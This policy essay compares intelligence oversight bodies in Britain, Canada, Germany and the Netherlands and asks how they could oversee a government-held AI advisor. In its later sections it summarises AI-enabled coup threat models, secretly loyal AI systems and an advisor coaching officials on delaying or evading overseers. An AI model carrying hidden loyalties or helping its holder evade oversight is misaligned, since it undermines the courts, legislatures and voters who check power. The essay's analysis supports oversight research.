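| Canada's review agency | Government, on the prime minister's advice | Everything except cabinet secrets | No | Technical staff who can inspect systems |
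| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | Government, on the prime minister's advice | What the minister relied on | Yes | Very small office |
| Germany's Independent Control Council | A parliamentary panel elects its judges | The foreign intelligence service's own files and systems | Yes | A separate inspection staff |
| Dutch pre-approval board | Government, from parliament's nominees | The request and answers to the board's questions | Yes | One of three members |
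| Dutch review committee | Government, from parliament's nominees | Nearly everything, by direct access | In some cases | Technical staff |

### Britain's committee and the prime minister

The nine members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee come from both houses of Parliament, read highly classified papers and elect their own chair. However, the committee cannot publish a report until the prime minister has checked it for secrets. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to lead the committee. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the vote with opposition support, and the party expelled him from its parliamentary group for several months.

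The committee has sometimes found out a great deal. After the September 11 attacks, British officers took part in an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 interviews of prisoners, most of them in American custody. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) draws on 40,000 documents and 50 hours of oral evidence. It lists 232 cases in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services when they knew of or suspected mistreatment, or should have suspected it. In three cases MI5 or MI6, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, paid or offered to help pay for a rendition, the secret transfer of a prisoner to another country.

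The committee counted 38 cases in 2002 alone in which officers reported mistreatment, and found it hard to understand how senior managers had missed the pattern. The agencies argued that the early cases they heard about were "isolated incidents", and each one may have looked isolated to the officer who reported it.

The committee then wanted to question the officers who had been there. Theresa May, the prime minister, imposed conditions that left the committee with four possible witnesses, none of whom could discuss specific cases. It decided it could not produce a credible account on those terms and ended the inquiry, so its findings are provisional.

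Johnson delayed a different report, on Russian interference in British politics. The committee sent him the final text in October 2019, and he had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election three weeks later. He cleared it after he won, but only the committee could publish it, and no new committee existed until July 2020. The committee wrote in the report that MI5 had at first sent six lines of text when asked about Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It complained mainly that the government had not tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the referendum.

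The Intelligence and Security Committee dissolves at every election. In 2024 it dissolved on 30 May, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until 16 December, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). A governing party would be most tempted to ask an AI advisor for electoral help during a campaign, when the committee does not exist.

### An overseer employed by the people it oversees

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, employs the committee's staff, although the committee oversees two of the department's intelligence units. *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office* (Dunton, 2025) reported that the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, publicly accused the department of "continued interference" in May 2025. Andrew Defty, a professor who studies the intelligence services, told The Record that the complaint was "dynamite".

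Budget figures support the part of the complaint about money. In 2013 the government agreed to give the Intelligence and Security Committee 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, while the two units the committee shares a department with had more than doubled in size. Spending by all the organizations it oversees had grown by £3 billion a year since 2014. The committee says problems with staff, governance and remit had at times left it unable to perform its legal duties. In May 2021 it opened an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud computing, and it was still receiving written evidence two years later.

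The committee's remit has also shrunk in practice. An agreement with the prime minister lists the organizations it may oversee, and the government has not updated that list since 2013. Since 2018, ministers have moved security work to departments that aren't on the list, such as business and education. Other parliamentary committees oversee those departments but cannot routinely handle secret papers. The committee argues that its remit covers all intelligence work regardless of the list. If the committee is wrong, a government could keep an AI advisor outside its oversight by assigning the advisor to an unlisted department.

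Ministers have promised improvements, and in May 2025 officials confirmed 15 extra posts for the Intelligence and Security Committee. As an opposition member, Dan Jarvis criticized prime ministers for not meeting the committee since 2014. He is now the minister who answers for the Cabinet Office, and in April 2026 he told Parliament that officials engage "routinely and constructively" with the committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

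### The double lock

British ministers once approved interception on their own, and a commissioner reviewed a sample of their warrants afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 introduced the "double lock", which requires a secretary of state and then a Judicial Commissioner to approve a warrant for the most intrusive powers (government statement on Parallel Parliament, 2025). These powers include listening to calls and hacking phones.

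Judicial Commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. They review the minister's conclusion that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, applying the principles courts use to review other government decisions. When Parliament debated the law, critics feared that judges would check only whether the minister had been rational. The final Act requires judges to take enough care to protect privacy, which means a closer review, but the minister still makes the original judgment. If a judge refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the chief judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider. In an emergency, an agency can begin immediately, but a judge must rule within three working days.

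An agency that wants to intercept a member of Parliament's communications generally also needs the prime minister's approval. This protects legislators from an overzealous agency, but if the prime minister wants the interception, only the judge can stop it. The prime minister also appoints the judges for three-year terms and decides whether to renew them. Three received another term in 2025, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025). Most have finished their careers on the bench and have little to gain from pleasing anyone, but a single longer term would remove the doubt that renewal creates.

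IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that the judges refused 13 applications in 2024, eight of them for hacking. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and most of those applicants then supplied enough or revised their requests. Unlike the FISA court, IPCO also has inspectors, so the organization that approves warrants can check how agencies use them. IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year.

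The inspectors need access to an agency's documents. In 2023 the Foreign Office refused them some for the first time, withholding assessments mentioned in applications for secret activity abroad. The foreign secretary confirmed the refusal on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, saying the papers fell outside the commissioner's remit. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, then used his power to compel disclosure to formally demand the papers from the next foreign secretary, and they arrived in September. Leveson insisted that it was up to IPCO to decide which documents were relevant. He was right, because officials who make that decision control what the inspectors can discover.

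Leveson had less success in a dispute over how MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, obtained records that companies handed over voluntarily. Under a code of practice, agencies were not supposed to invite telecommunications companies to hand over customers' data in certain ways. The two agencies read the passage narrowly. Leveson ruled that they were wrong, although he accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable. The government then removed the passage from the next version of the code. The change may have been sensible, and Parliament had a chance to consider it, but it shows that a government that writes the rules can respond to an adverse ruling by changing them.

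### What MI5 told the judges

The most serious British failure concerns a violent MI5 informer known as Agent X. In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying him. MI5 told the court it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether anyone is an agent. But one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that the man worked for MI5, and the journalist had records of their conversations.

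IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures". An MI5 officer knew what he had done and did not report it, and others there also knew. MI5 gave a false account to two courts and twice to IPCO, although its file on the agent contained evidence that should have made someone check. Leveson said that such failings "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

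IPCO's inspectors had reviewed the case in 2022 and found significant faults in how MI5 managed the agent. They had wide legal powers and were doing their job, yet only a journalist's notes exposed the lie. If MI5's conversation with the BBC had gone through a system that kept a complete record, the inspectors could have checked it themselves. A query log would let inspectors check officials' exchanges with an AI advisor in the same way, but it would not capture important discussions held elsewhere, such as by telephone.

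### Canada splits the work in three

Members of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians sit in the two chambers and hold security clearances, but the body is not formally a committee of Parliament. The prime minister chooses its chair and can order changes to a report to protect secrets. Ministers can refuse the committee certain information and stop it from reviewing an ongoing operation.

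In June 2024 the committee reported that some members of Parliament had knowingly helped foreign governments interfere in Canadian politics, but it could not name them in public. Two party leaders with security clearances then read the secret version. Elizabeth May of the Greens said it relieved her, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed. Voters could not tell which of them had read it correctly. In January 2025 Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge leading a public inquiry, reported finding no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. Legislators may therefore leave the public more confused even when they have seen the same secret evidence.

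Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) employs full-time specialists. NSIRA explains that it can examine the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications, and the national security work of every other federal department. Its remit therefore still covers an activity if the government moves it to another department, which avoids the British problem of an outdated list. The agency's recommendations are not binding, but departments publish replies to them.

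A third body, the Intelligence Commissioner, has a veto. The commissioner, a retired judge, reviews ministers' authorizations for CSE's foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work and for some CSIS activities that would otherwise be illegal. An authorization lasts up to a year and takes effect only if the commissioner approves it, according to *What the overseer saw* (2026) on the specialist blog Lux Ex Umbra. He assesses whether the minister's reasons are reasonable. In 2025 Commissioner Simon Noël received 14 authorizations and approved 13 in full and one in part (Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high*). Agencies can act on his remarks even when he approves a request, and the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report* has a section on how those remarks strengthen oversight. The office's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report* shows that the review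 work cost about 1.6 million Canadian dollars and took 4.5 full-time staff for that financial year. A staff that small can study 14 authorizations closely but could not follow thousands of conversations with an AI advisor.

### When the security service misled the court

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) needs a warrant from the Federal Court for its most intrusive investigations. As in the FISA court, the target has no lawyer at the hearing, so the service owes the judge a duty of candour, which means it must volunteer facts that hurt its case.

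Federal Court judges have repeatedly found breaches of this duty. In 2013 Richard Mosley ruled that CSIS had obtained warrants to watch Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask allied agencies to help. In 2016 Noël, then a judge, ruled that CSIS had for ten years unlawfully kept data about people who were not suspects, and had failed to tell the court about its data programme. In a decision that became public in July 2020, Patrick Gleeson found that CSIS had not told judges that it had probably collected some of the information in its warrant applications illegally, for example by paying sources in ways that may have broken the law against financing terrorism. He blamed institutional failings at CSIS and the Justice Department, whose lawyers had known about the legal problem.

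Paying an informer inside a terrorist group is often good intelligence work, and Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let CSIS authorize some such conduct. But the judge was entitled to know how CSIS had obtained the evidence before relying on it. Gleeson recommended an outside review, and ministers gave the job to NSIRA, which reported in 2022. This division of labour is useful because a judge who discovers one false application can refer the wider problem to people who can search the files.

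### Germany and the American search terms

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched communications for the NSA at a listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The NSA supplied millions of "selectors", such as telephone numbers and email addresses, and the BND was supposed to remove any that harmed German interests. In April 2015 the public learned that many had targeted European governments and companies. The BND had rejected about 40,000 selectors over the years.

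A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, was already investigating the NSA and asked for the list of rejected selectors. The government refused because the United States had not agreed to release it. Under the "third-party rule", a service that receives secret information from an ally may not pass it to anyone else without the ally's consent, and the government applied this rule to its own parliament. The government allowed one person, the retired federal judge Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report on it. He concluded that the NSA had clearly broken its agreements with Germany, but the committee members could not check his findings against the list.

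Opposition members sued, but in October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the government. It accepted that the committee had a right to evidence, but thought that releasing the list against American wishes could damage cooperation that Germany's security depended on. Graulich's report had also given the committee much of what it needed. The security concern was reasonable, since German agencies rely heavily on American warnings of terrorist attacks. Still, the ruling meant that a foreign government's objection could keep a parliament from seeing what its own intelligence service had been asked to do.

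The same court took a stricter view of oversight in May 2020. Journalists, most of them foreigners, and the group Reporters Without Borders had challenged the BND's interception of foreigners' communications abroad. The court held that the German constitution protects the privacy of people outside Germany from German agencies, and it gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to write a new law. The law had to provide for a court-like body with the power to make final decisions and a separate body that could inspect on its own initiative. The court also said that the third-party rule must not obstruct either body, and that the government should seek agreements under which allies would no longer treat these overseers as third parties.

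The Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Six experienced federal judges serve twelve-year terms and rule on the legality of the BND's main foreign interception and hacking orders, generally before these take effect. If they find an order unlawful, the BND cannot carry it out. An administrative branch conducts inspections. The council can enter the BND's offices and examine computer systems that only the BND controls, so it may not have access to a system shared with an ally.

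### A technician on the Dutch board

A Dutch law that took effect in 2018 created a three-member board, the TIB, to check that a minister's permission is lawful before the intelligence services hack a computer, tap a telephone or intercept cable traffic. At least two members must be former judges with long experience, and the third has in practice been a technical expert. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the operation cannot go ahead.

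The technical member can ask questions that a lawyer might not think of. For instance, hacking one suspect's email provider may put its other customers at risk if the method damages the provider's software. The board required the services to describe such risks in advance, and the services complained that they often could not. A hostile hacking group may move to a new server within hours, and officers do not know what they will find on a machine until they have access to it.

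The government responded with a temporary law, in force since July 2024, for investigations of countries that run offensive cyber programmes. The law moved some of the checks from the board to the review committee, the CTIVD, which monitors operations while they are under way and can order the services to stop. It also lets the government appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the board's technical member, had resigned over the plan in 2022, arguing that it would remove the part of the board's work that needed his expertise.

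Both sides had a reasonable case. Advance permission means little if nobody can predict the operation, but a reviewer who arrives later faces pressure not to interrupt an operation that is producing results. The review committee was at least equipped for the task, because its staff have direct access to the services' systems rather than waiting for an agency to choose documents for them. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the committee's complaints branch used a binding power to order the services to delete five large datasets. Most of the people in those datasets were of no interest to the services.

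### Why refusal rates are a poor comparison

British judges refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 applications they could rule on in 2024, or about 0.2%. Canada's commissioner rejected part of one authorization out of 14, or 7%. The Dutch board found a few per cent of requests unlawful in its early years. Ranking the three countries by these figures would be almost meaningless.

A British warrant often concerns one person or group, while a Canadian authorization can cover an entire type of activity for a year. If Canada split the same activity into 1,000 requests and the commissioner objected to two of them, his refusal rate would match the British one. The British table also has no obvious equivalent to his partial approval. British applications that officials revise after a judge's questions count as approved, as in the FISA court.

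The bodies also apply different tests. A Dutch board member asks whether the permission is lawful, including whether it is proportionate, while the Canadian commissioner asks whether a minister's reasons are reasonable. More useful figures would show how many requests officials withdrew or narrowed, and how often a later inspection found that a judge had relied on a false statement.

### The first reviews of AI

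Some of these overseers have started to look at AI. In 2024 IPCO defined which uses of AI fall within its remit, and its inspectors now apply that definition on their visits. The definition covers AI that helps officials write a warrant application, carry out surveillance, analyse the data they collect, or decide what to keep. It also includes AI features inside ordinary office software, so an agency can't avoid inspection by buying a commercial product.

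A Technology Advisory Panel, chaired in 2024 by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, advises the judges on technical matters. Its members helped to draft the definition and joined inspections of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ that year, according to IPCO. Unlike the Dutch technical member, they have no vote. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% lower than the year before, and the office has warned that further cuts may mean fewer or shallower inspections.

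Canada has the most directly relevant review. On 27 October 2025, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers that it would examine how national security and intelligence bodies use and govern AI (NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025)). It cited its legal right to full and timely access, and said that it might ask for access to systems and carry out "independent inspections of some technical systems". It has apparently not yet published its findings on AI.

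The tools under review are modest. CKOM reported that CSIS planned to test AI in early 2026 for transcribing recordings, translating and examining documents, along with a chatbot-style tool. But inspectors will face a small version of the problem of overseeing a government-held AI advisor. An analyst's question to a chatbot may be the only sign of what the analyst was trying to find out, so inspectors will learn a lot from whether CSIS kept the questions.

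### Which powers would work on an advisor

Direct access to systems is the oversight power that would transfer best to a government-held AI advisor. An inspector who could open the advisor's query log without asking its holder would not have to guess which documents to request, and the holder could not remove an embarrassing exchange before handing over the records. The inspector would also need to test whether the log was complete, for example by asking the advisor a question and checking that it appeared in the log.

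Britain has some experience of auditing what officials search for and why. MI5 officers must record their reasons for searching bulk personal datasets, large collections of information mostly about people who aren't suspects. When MI5 tightened its audits of these reasons, its reported errors rose from 43 in 2023 to 113 in 2024. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) found that most were typing mistakes. The increase reflects the tighter audits more than the officers' conduct, and a government with an AI advisor should expect a similar rise if its overseers audit its use properly. But an auditor can fairly easily check whether a search term matches the person under investigation, while it is harder to check whether a minister asked about regional unemployment to help the unemployed or to win a by-election.

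A binding power to refuse would check some of the actions officials take on the advisor's advice. If it told British officials whose phone to hack, they would still need approval from a minister and a judge. The judge could ask about the advisor, since IPCO's definition covers AI that supports an application. But officials would need no warrant to use its advice to choose the date of an election, draft a speech or appoint a loyal regulator, so none of these judges would see that advice.

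The Dutch dispute suggests that requiring approval for each question to the AI in advance would frustrate everyone involved, because an official's next question depends on the last answer, much as a hacker's next step depends on what is on the server. A board could sensibly approve a whole project, such as a search for flaws in a rival's encryption, and let reviewers watch the conversation as it develops. The reviewers would need the power to stop it, as the Dutch review committee now has in some investigations.

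Britain also has a precedent for deciding what to do if the search succeeds. When GCHQ discovers a flaw in widely used technology, it decides whether to have the flaw fixed or keep it for spying, and IPCO oversees how it makes that decision. If an advisor found a way to break common encryption, the government would face the same choice with far higher stakes. The commissioner could ask why the government had kept the method secret, though he could not tell the public.

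A technical member could explain such a flaw to colleagues and notice when an agency described a new use of the advisor as routine maintenance. A vote would give that member more influence than the British panel has. But engineers have no special qualification to judge whether a strategy for a trade dispute is wise or a question about the opposition is improper. The board would also need members with political and legal experience, and Graulich's case is a warning against relying on a single trusted reader.

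### Secrets that belong to an ally

The third-party rule would cause more trouble for an advisor than it did for a list of telephone numbers. After studying Britain's foreign partnerships, the Intelligence and Security Committee reported that almost every aspect of intelligence work relies on or benefits from cooperation with other countries. An advisor used by an intelligence agency would presumably read allied reports too. A single answer could combine an American intercept, a French source and a newspaper article, and they might be impossible to separate. If any ally could object to disclosure, the holder could have a reason to withhold nearly every answer.

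The allied state might also own the AI advisor. The leading models are American, so Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands could easily end up using an advisor they do not control. A British inspector might then be able to read what British officials asked but have no right to examine the system, its training or its full log. Germany's council would face a similar limit, because it has the right to inspect only systems that the BND alone controls. If the Americans sent only finished advice, German or British overseers might not know that an AI had produced it.

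In 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland complained in a joint statement that their countries' intelligence services could exchange secret data, but the oversight bodies could not discuss that data with one another. They now meet in a working group that Britain's IPCO has joined, though they can compare methods more easily than cases.

The German court's remedy is better. A government would persuade its allies to treat an overseer as part of the government that receives the secret, so that judges and inspectors could read allied material without releasing it to anyone else. An ally might still refuse, and a small country that depends on another country's advisor would have little to bargain with. It could make its overseers' access a condition of using the advisor, but it would have to be willing to go without the advisor's answers.

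Without such a condition, officials could also avoid their own overseers by going through an ally. CSIS did something like this when it turned to allied agencies without telling the Federal Court. If judges had forbidden a minister to ask a question, the minister could ask a foreign counterpart to put it to another country's advisor, and the reply would be marked as an ally's secret.

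## How an AI advisor differs from a spying programme

When an agency taps a phone or pays an informer, overseers can ask who authorized it and under which law. A government that consults an AI advisor may so far have only held a conversation. This changes the work of committees, courts and inspectors, because the law shields a leader's conversations with advisers and the government can use those conversations to prepare for its overseers. The advisor's reasoning may also be hard to follow, and both officials and overseers may trust the advisor too much. However, the advisor can keep a complete record of what people ask it.

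### Advice is better protected than action

American presidents can often refuse to reveal what their advisers told them. The Supreme Court recognized this presidential communications privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the case about the White House tapes. It reasoned that people who expect the public to hear their remarks will speak less candidly, and that presidents will then make worse decisions. But the Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, because a general interest in confidentiality had to yield to a "demonstrated, specific need for evidence" in a criminal trial.

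The D.C. Circuit worked out the details of the privilege in *In re Sealed Case* (1997). A grand jury was investigating whether Mike Espy, Bill Clinton's agriculture secretary, had improperly accepted gifts. It demanded the documents used to prepare a report in which the White House counsel had advised Clinton on whether to take action against Espy. The White House withheld 84 of them. Prosecutors argued that the privilege could not apply, since Clinton had received only the final report.

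In *In re Sealed Case*, the court distinguished two privileges. The deliberative process privilege covers discussions anywhere in the executive branch before officials make a decision. It generally does not cover plain facts, and judges routinely deny it when the papers may reveal government misconduct. The presidential communications privilege is stronger and covers whole documents, including the facts in them. The court held that it extends to papers that senior White House advisers prepare while forming their advice, even if the president never sees them. Investigators can overcome it only by showing that the papers probably contain important evidence unavailable elsewhere. The grand jury had shown enough need for records of what Espy or his lawyer had told the White House. A jury later acquitted Espy (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013).

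No court appears to have decided whether executive privilege covers a president's questions to an AI. Courts would probably protect both the questions and the answers when the president or a close aide had asked, because a question reveals what the president was considering, whoever answers it, and an answer usually reveals the question. The *Nixon* ruling based the privilege partly on presidents' need to explore alternatives in private, which applies here too. One argument against protection is that the privilege exists to keep human advisers candid, and an AI has no career to protect.

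The protection would be weaker elsewhere in the government. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit refused to extend the presidential privilege to Justice Department pardon papers that had never reached the president's office. If an NSA analyst asked the advisor a question for the agency's own purposes, only the deliberative process privilege would normally apply, and evidence of misconduct could defeat it. The stronger presidential privilege would cover the same question from the White House, which gives a president another reason to keep the advisor there.

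A president might also use the advisor as a lawyer, but this would probably add little protection in a criminal case. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Bruce Lindsey* (1998) that government lawyers cannot use the ordinary attorney-client privilege to withhold information about a federal crime from a grand jury.

These rulings favour criminal investigators over Congress. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit refused to give the Senate Watergate committee the tapes it wanted, partly because a House committee already had copies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications*, neither Congress nor the president seems to have taken such a dispute to court before the 1970s, and courts have since urged the two branches to settle. A committee that wanted the advisor's transcripts would therefore have to bargain for them. A grand jury could compel their release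 more easily, but federal prosecutors work for the president.

The privilege is still less absolute than the state secrets privilege. It can also lapse in practice when the presidency changes hands. President Joe Biden declined to support Donald Trump's claim of privilege over papers about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court refused to stop a House committee from getting them.

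### Records and immunity

The Presidential Records Act, which the White House is now contesting, covers paper and electronic material that presidents and their staff create or receive in their official work. A transcript of an official question to the advisor would almost certainly qualify. But a president can keep records of confidential advice closed to the public for up to 12 years after leaving office.

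The Act also treats material that relates only to the president's own election as personal. If a president asked the advisor how to win a second term, the transcript might therefore belong to the president, even though it would be among those overseers most wanted to see.

*Trump v. United States* (2024) makes it harder to prosecute a president for acting on the advisor's answers. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. They have at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts and none for private ones. Judges may not consider a president's motive when deciding whether an act was official. Five justices held that prosecutors generally cannot use immune acts as evidence, even in a trial for private conduct.

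Suppose a president asks the advisor which opponents to investigate, then orders the Justice Department to investigate them. In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials. The advisor's transcript might prove that the president wanted to punish critics, but a court would have to ignore that motive when deciding whether the order was an official act, and a jury might never see the transcript.

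A question about re-election could be treated the opposite way. If it counts as private, the president has no immunity for it but has a better claim to keep the transcript. The ruling still allows impeachment, and it gives no immunity to aides who carry out an order, though a president can pardon them.

### Asking how to handle the overseers

Unlike a wiretap, an AI advisor could draft a legal defence of its own use and predict which facts would satisfy a committee without prompting another question. Its holder could ask how long to delay a document so that the members who wanted it would have left office, or which reading of a statute a particular judge would accept. Spies have also used their tools on overseers, as the CIA did when it searched Senate investigators' files. The agency learned from that search only what the investigators had, whereas an advisor could also suggest what to do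 about it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a larger version of this danger. The paper, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, identifies three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that obey only them. Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. An advisor that takes no actions raises mainly the third risk, though a hidden loyalty could also slant its advice.

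Their argument begins with the fact that leaders who try to remove the limits on their power face courts, parties and officials who try to stop them. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. That outcome was at times in doubt. In 2002 opponents briefly detained President Hugo Chávez, who returned to office and later won re-election.

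If a leader and the leader's opponents can consult equally good AI, they may keep each other in check. If only the leader can, the leader may win elections by larger margins, choose better allies, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards, and remove checks one at a time with a plausible excuse for each. Political scientists call this gradual process backsliding, and it is a more likely danger than a coup in an established democracy, where soldiers rarely attempt one.

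Forethought illustrates the argument with a fictional head of state who puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He brings selective lawsuits against opponents, stages a cyberattack that appears to come from abroad, and uses it to claim emergency powers. Then he dissolves the legislature. An advisor could plan all of this, but people would have to carry out the cyberattack and enforce the order dissolving the legislature. The early steps would need much less help from people who knew their purpose.

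### Why one national project raises the risk

Several companies now build leading AI models, so if a government misused one, its opponents could consult another. A single national project would remove those alternatives. According to Forethought, it would also have little reason to share its best systems, because it would not be competing for customers.

Such a project would be hard for outsiders to inspect. If its AI were far ahead of everyone else's, they might not know how to detect a hidden loyalty in it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems it used to do so might have the same hidden loyalty. If every department relied on one system, a single flaw or act of sabotage would affect them all.

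The three researchers acknowledge that centralization also has advantages. It could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money and time for safety work, and make the technology harder to steal. They conclude that governments should avoid centralization unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over its rivals, as supporters of a national project often claim, it would give the few people controlling it a similar advantage over their own country. A race would also force them to work quickly and secretly, without public input. This reasoning is strongest for AI that can operate weapons. An advisor would give its holder less power, because the holder would still need soldiers to obey orders.

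Companies can concentrate power in the same way. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most capable AI systems are first used inside the firms that build them, where power could accumulate without outsiders noticing. They add that many of the same concerns would remain if a government project absorbed those firms.

### How large would the advantage be?

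Leaders already have clever people to help them manage overseers. In 1986 Justice Department lawyers interpreted a requirement for "timely" notice in a way that let the president decide when to tell Congress about a covert action. Campaign strategists, lobbyists and press secretaries do much of the other work of managing overseers. So the advisor would partly be a better version of help that every president already has.

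Human advisors have consciences and reputations. In 2004 Justice Department lawyers refused to certify part of the NSA's surveillance, and senior officials prepared to resign over it. An aide who helps plan something disgraceful may later testify about it or write a memoir. Engineers could train an AI advisor to refuse improper requests, but whoever controlled it might order them to remove the refusals.

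Even the people who warned of the danger are unsure how much strategic advice would achieve. Forethought says it is "not clear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans" in politics and strategy. Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thought the most obvious use of that access would be to ask how to get loyal AI systems into the armed forces.

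Davidson also expected AI systems to become skilled at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, so AI systems can practise on millions of examples. A political plan takes years to succeed or fail, and many other events in the meantime can affect the outcome. The cryptographic discoveries that the AI companies announced in December 2026 fit this order.

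*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. AI's speed and lack of emotion may be weaknesses in an international crisis, when leaders often need to imagine an opponent's position, understand intangible losses, and slow events down. The paper concerns ordinary commercial models. An advisor that was superhuman at strategy would presumably understand all this, but no one has yet shown that so large an advantage is possible.

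A smaller advantage might still be enough to defeat oversight. The holder may only need to delay an inquiry until the next election, and the committee running it has a few dozen staff who already know less than the agency, whereas a leader has to persuade millions of voters to win a landslide. Competent advice about procedure could be very useful for delaying an inquiry long before any advisor could plan a coup.

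### The double black box

Overseers might know that the holder had consulted the advisor but not understand why it gave the advice it did. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the combination of government secrecy and unexplained AI a "double black box". She set out the idea in an essay on the legal site Just Security and developed it in a 2025 book, both titled *The Double Black Box*.

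Deeks describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer box is national security decision-making, which classification hides from the public and which Congress and the courts check only weakly. Deeks argues that this box has grown over the past two decades along with presidential power. The inner box is the AI, since users and even programmers generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. As a result, overseers struggle to check officials who do not fully understand their own decisions.

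Deeks wants national security decisions to be lawful and effective, with someone accountable for them and a duty to justify them. She argues that each of these four goals already faces a problem that AI makes worse.

| What an overseer asks | The existing difficulty | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was it legal? | Unlawful activity is hard to find | It may be unclear whether using a particular tool complies with the law |
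| Was it a good choice? | The overseer lacks information | The quality of the AI's recommendation is hard to judge |
| Who was at fault? | Many officials took part | It may be unclear who is responsible for the AI's error |
| What was the reason? | Officials can cite classification | Officials may be unable to explain the recommendation |

Her argument applies even to well-meaning officials. Secrecy encourages sloppy work and groupthink, and people who work in secret have the same biases as everyone else. Outsiders with different goals can correct some of these mistakes, but only if they can see and understand what the officials are doing.

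Patel (2025) picks out some practical examples in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a generally favourable review of the book. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or why an AI-powered weapon failed, so they may not realize which incidents to investigate. Competition with China may also make them reluctant to investigate.

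The argument fits some kinds of AI better than others. Several of Deeks's examples, such as systems that identify objects in drone footage or carry out cyber operations, may offer no explanation that a legislator could read. An advisor would answer in ordinary language and could give reasons, which a committee could dispute as it does an official's memo. But the stated reasons might not match the process that produced the answer, and a superhuman advisor's argument might be too long or difficult for anyone to check. These problems matter most for strategic advice, which people cannot test the way they can test an attack on a cipher.

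Human advisers are also opaque. A committee cannot see whether an aide recommended a military strike from conviction or ambition, but it can question the aide under oath, compare the answers with other evidence, and ask prosecutors to consider charges if the aide lies. The threat of prison would not deter an AI advisor, but inspectors with access could ask fresh copies of it the same question in fifty different ways, and no copy would remember the earlier versions. Few human aides would tolerate such questioning, and any who did would remember their earlier answers.

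### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound. Either could affect the officials who consult an AI advisor and the overseers who review those officials' actions.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on future military officers. In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and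 could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether participants were told its source had been extensively tested.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves. When the AI contradicted their first answer, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following its advice, estimated with a statistical model, was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

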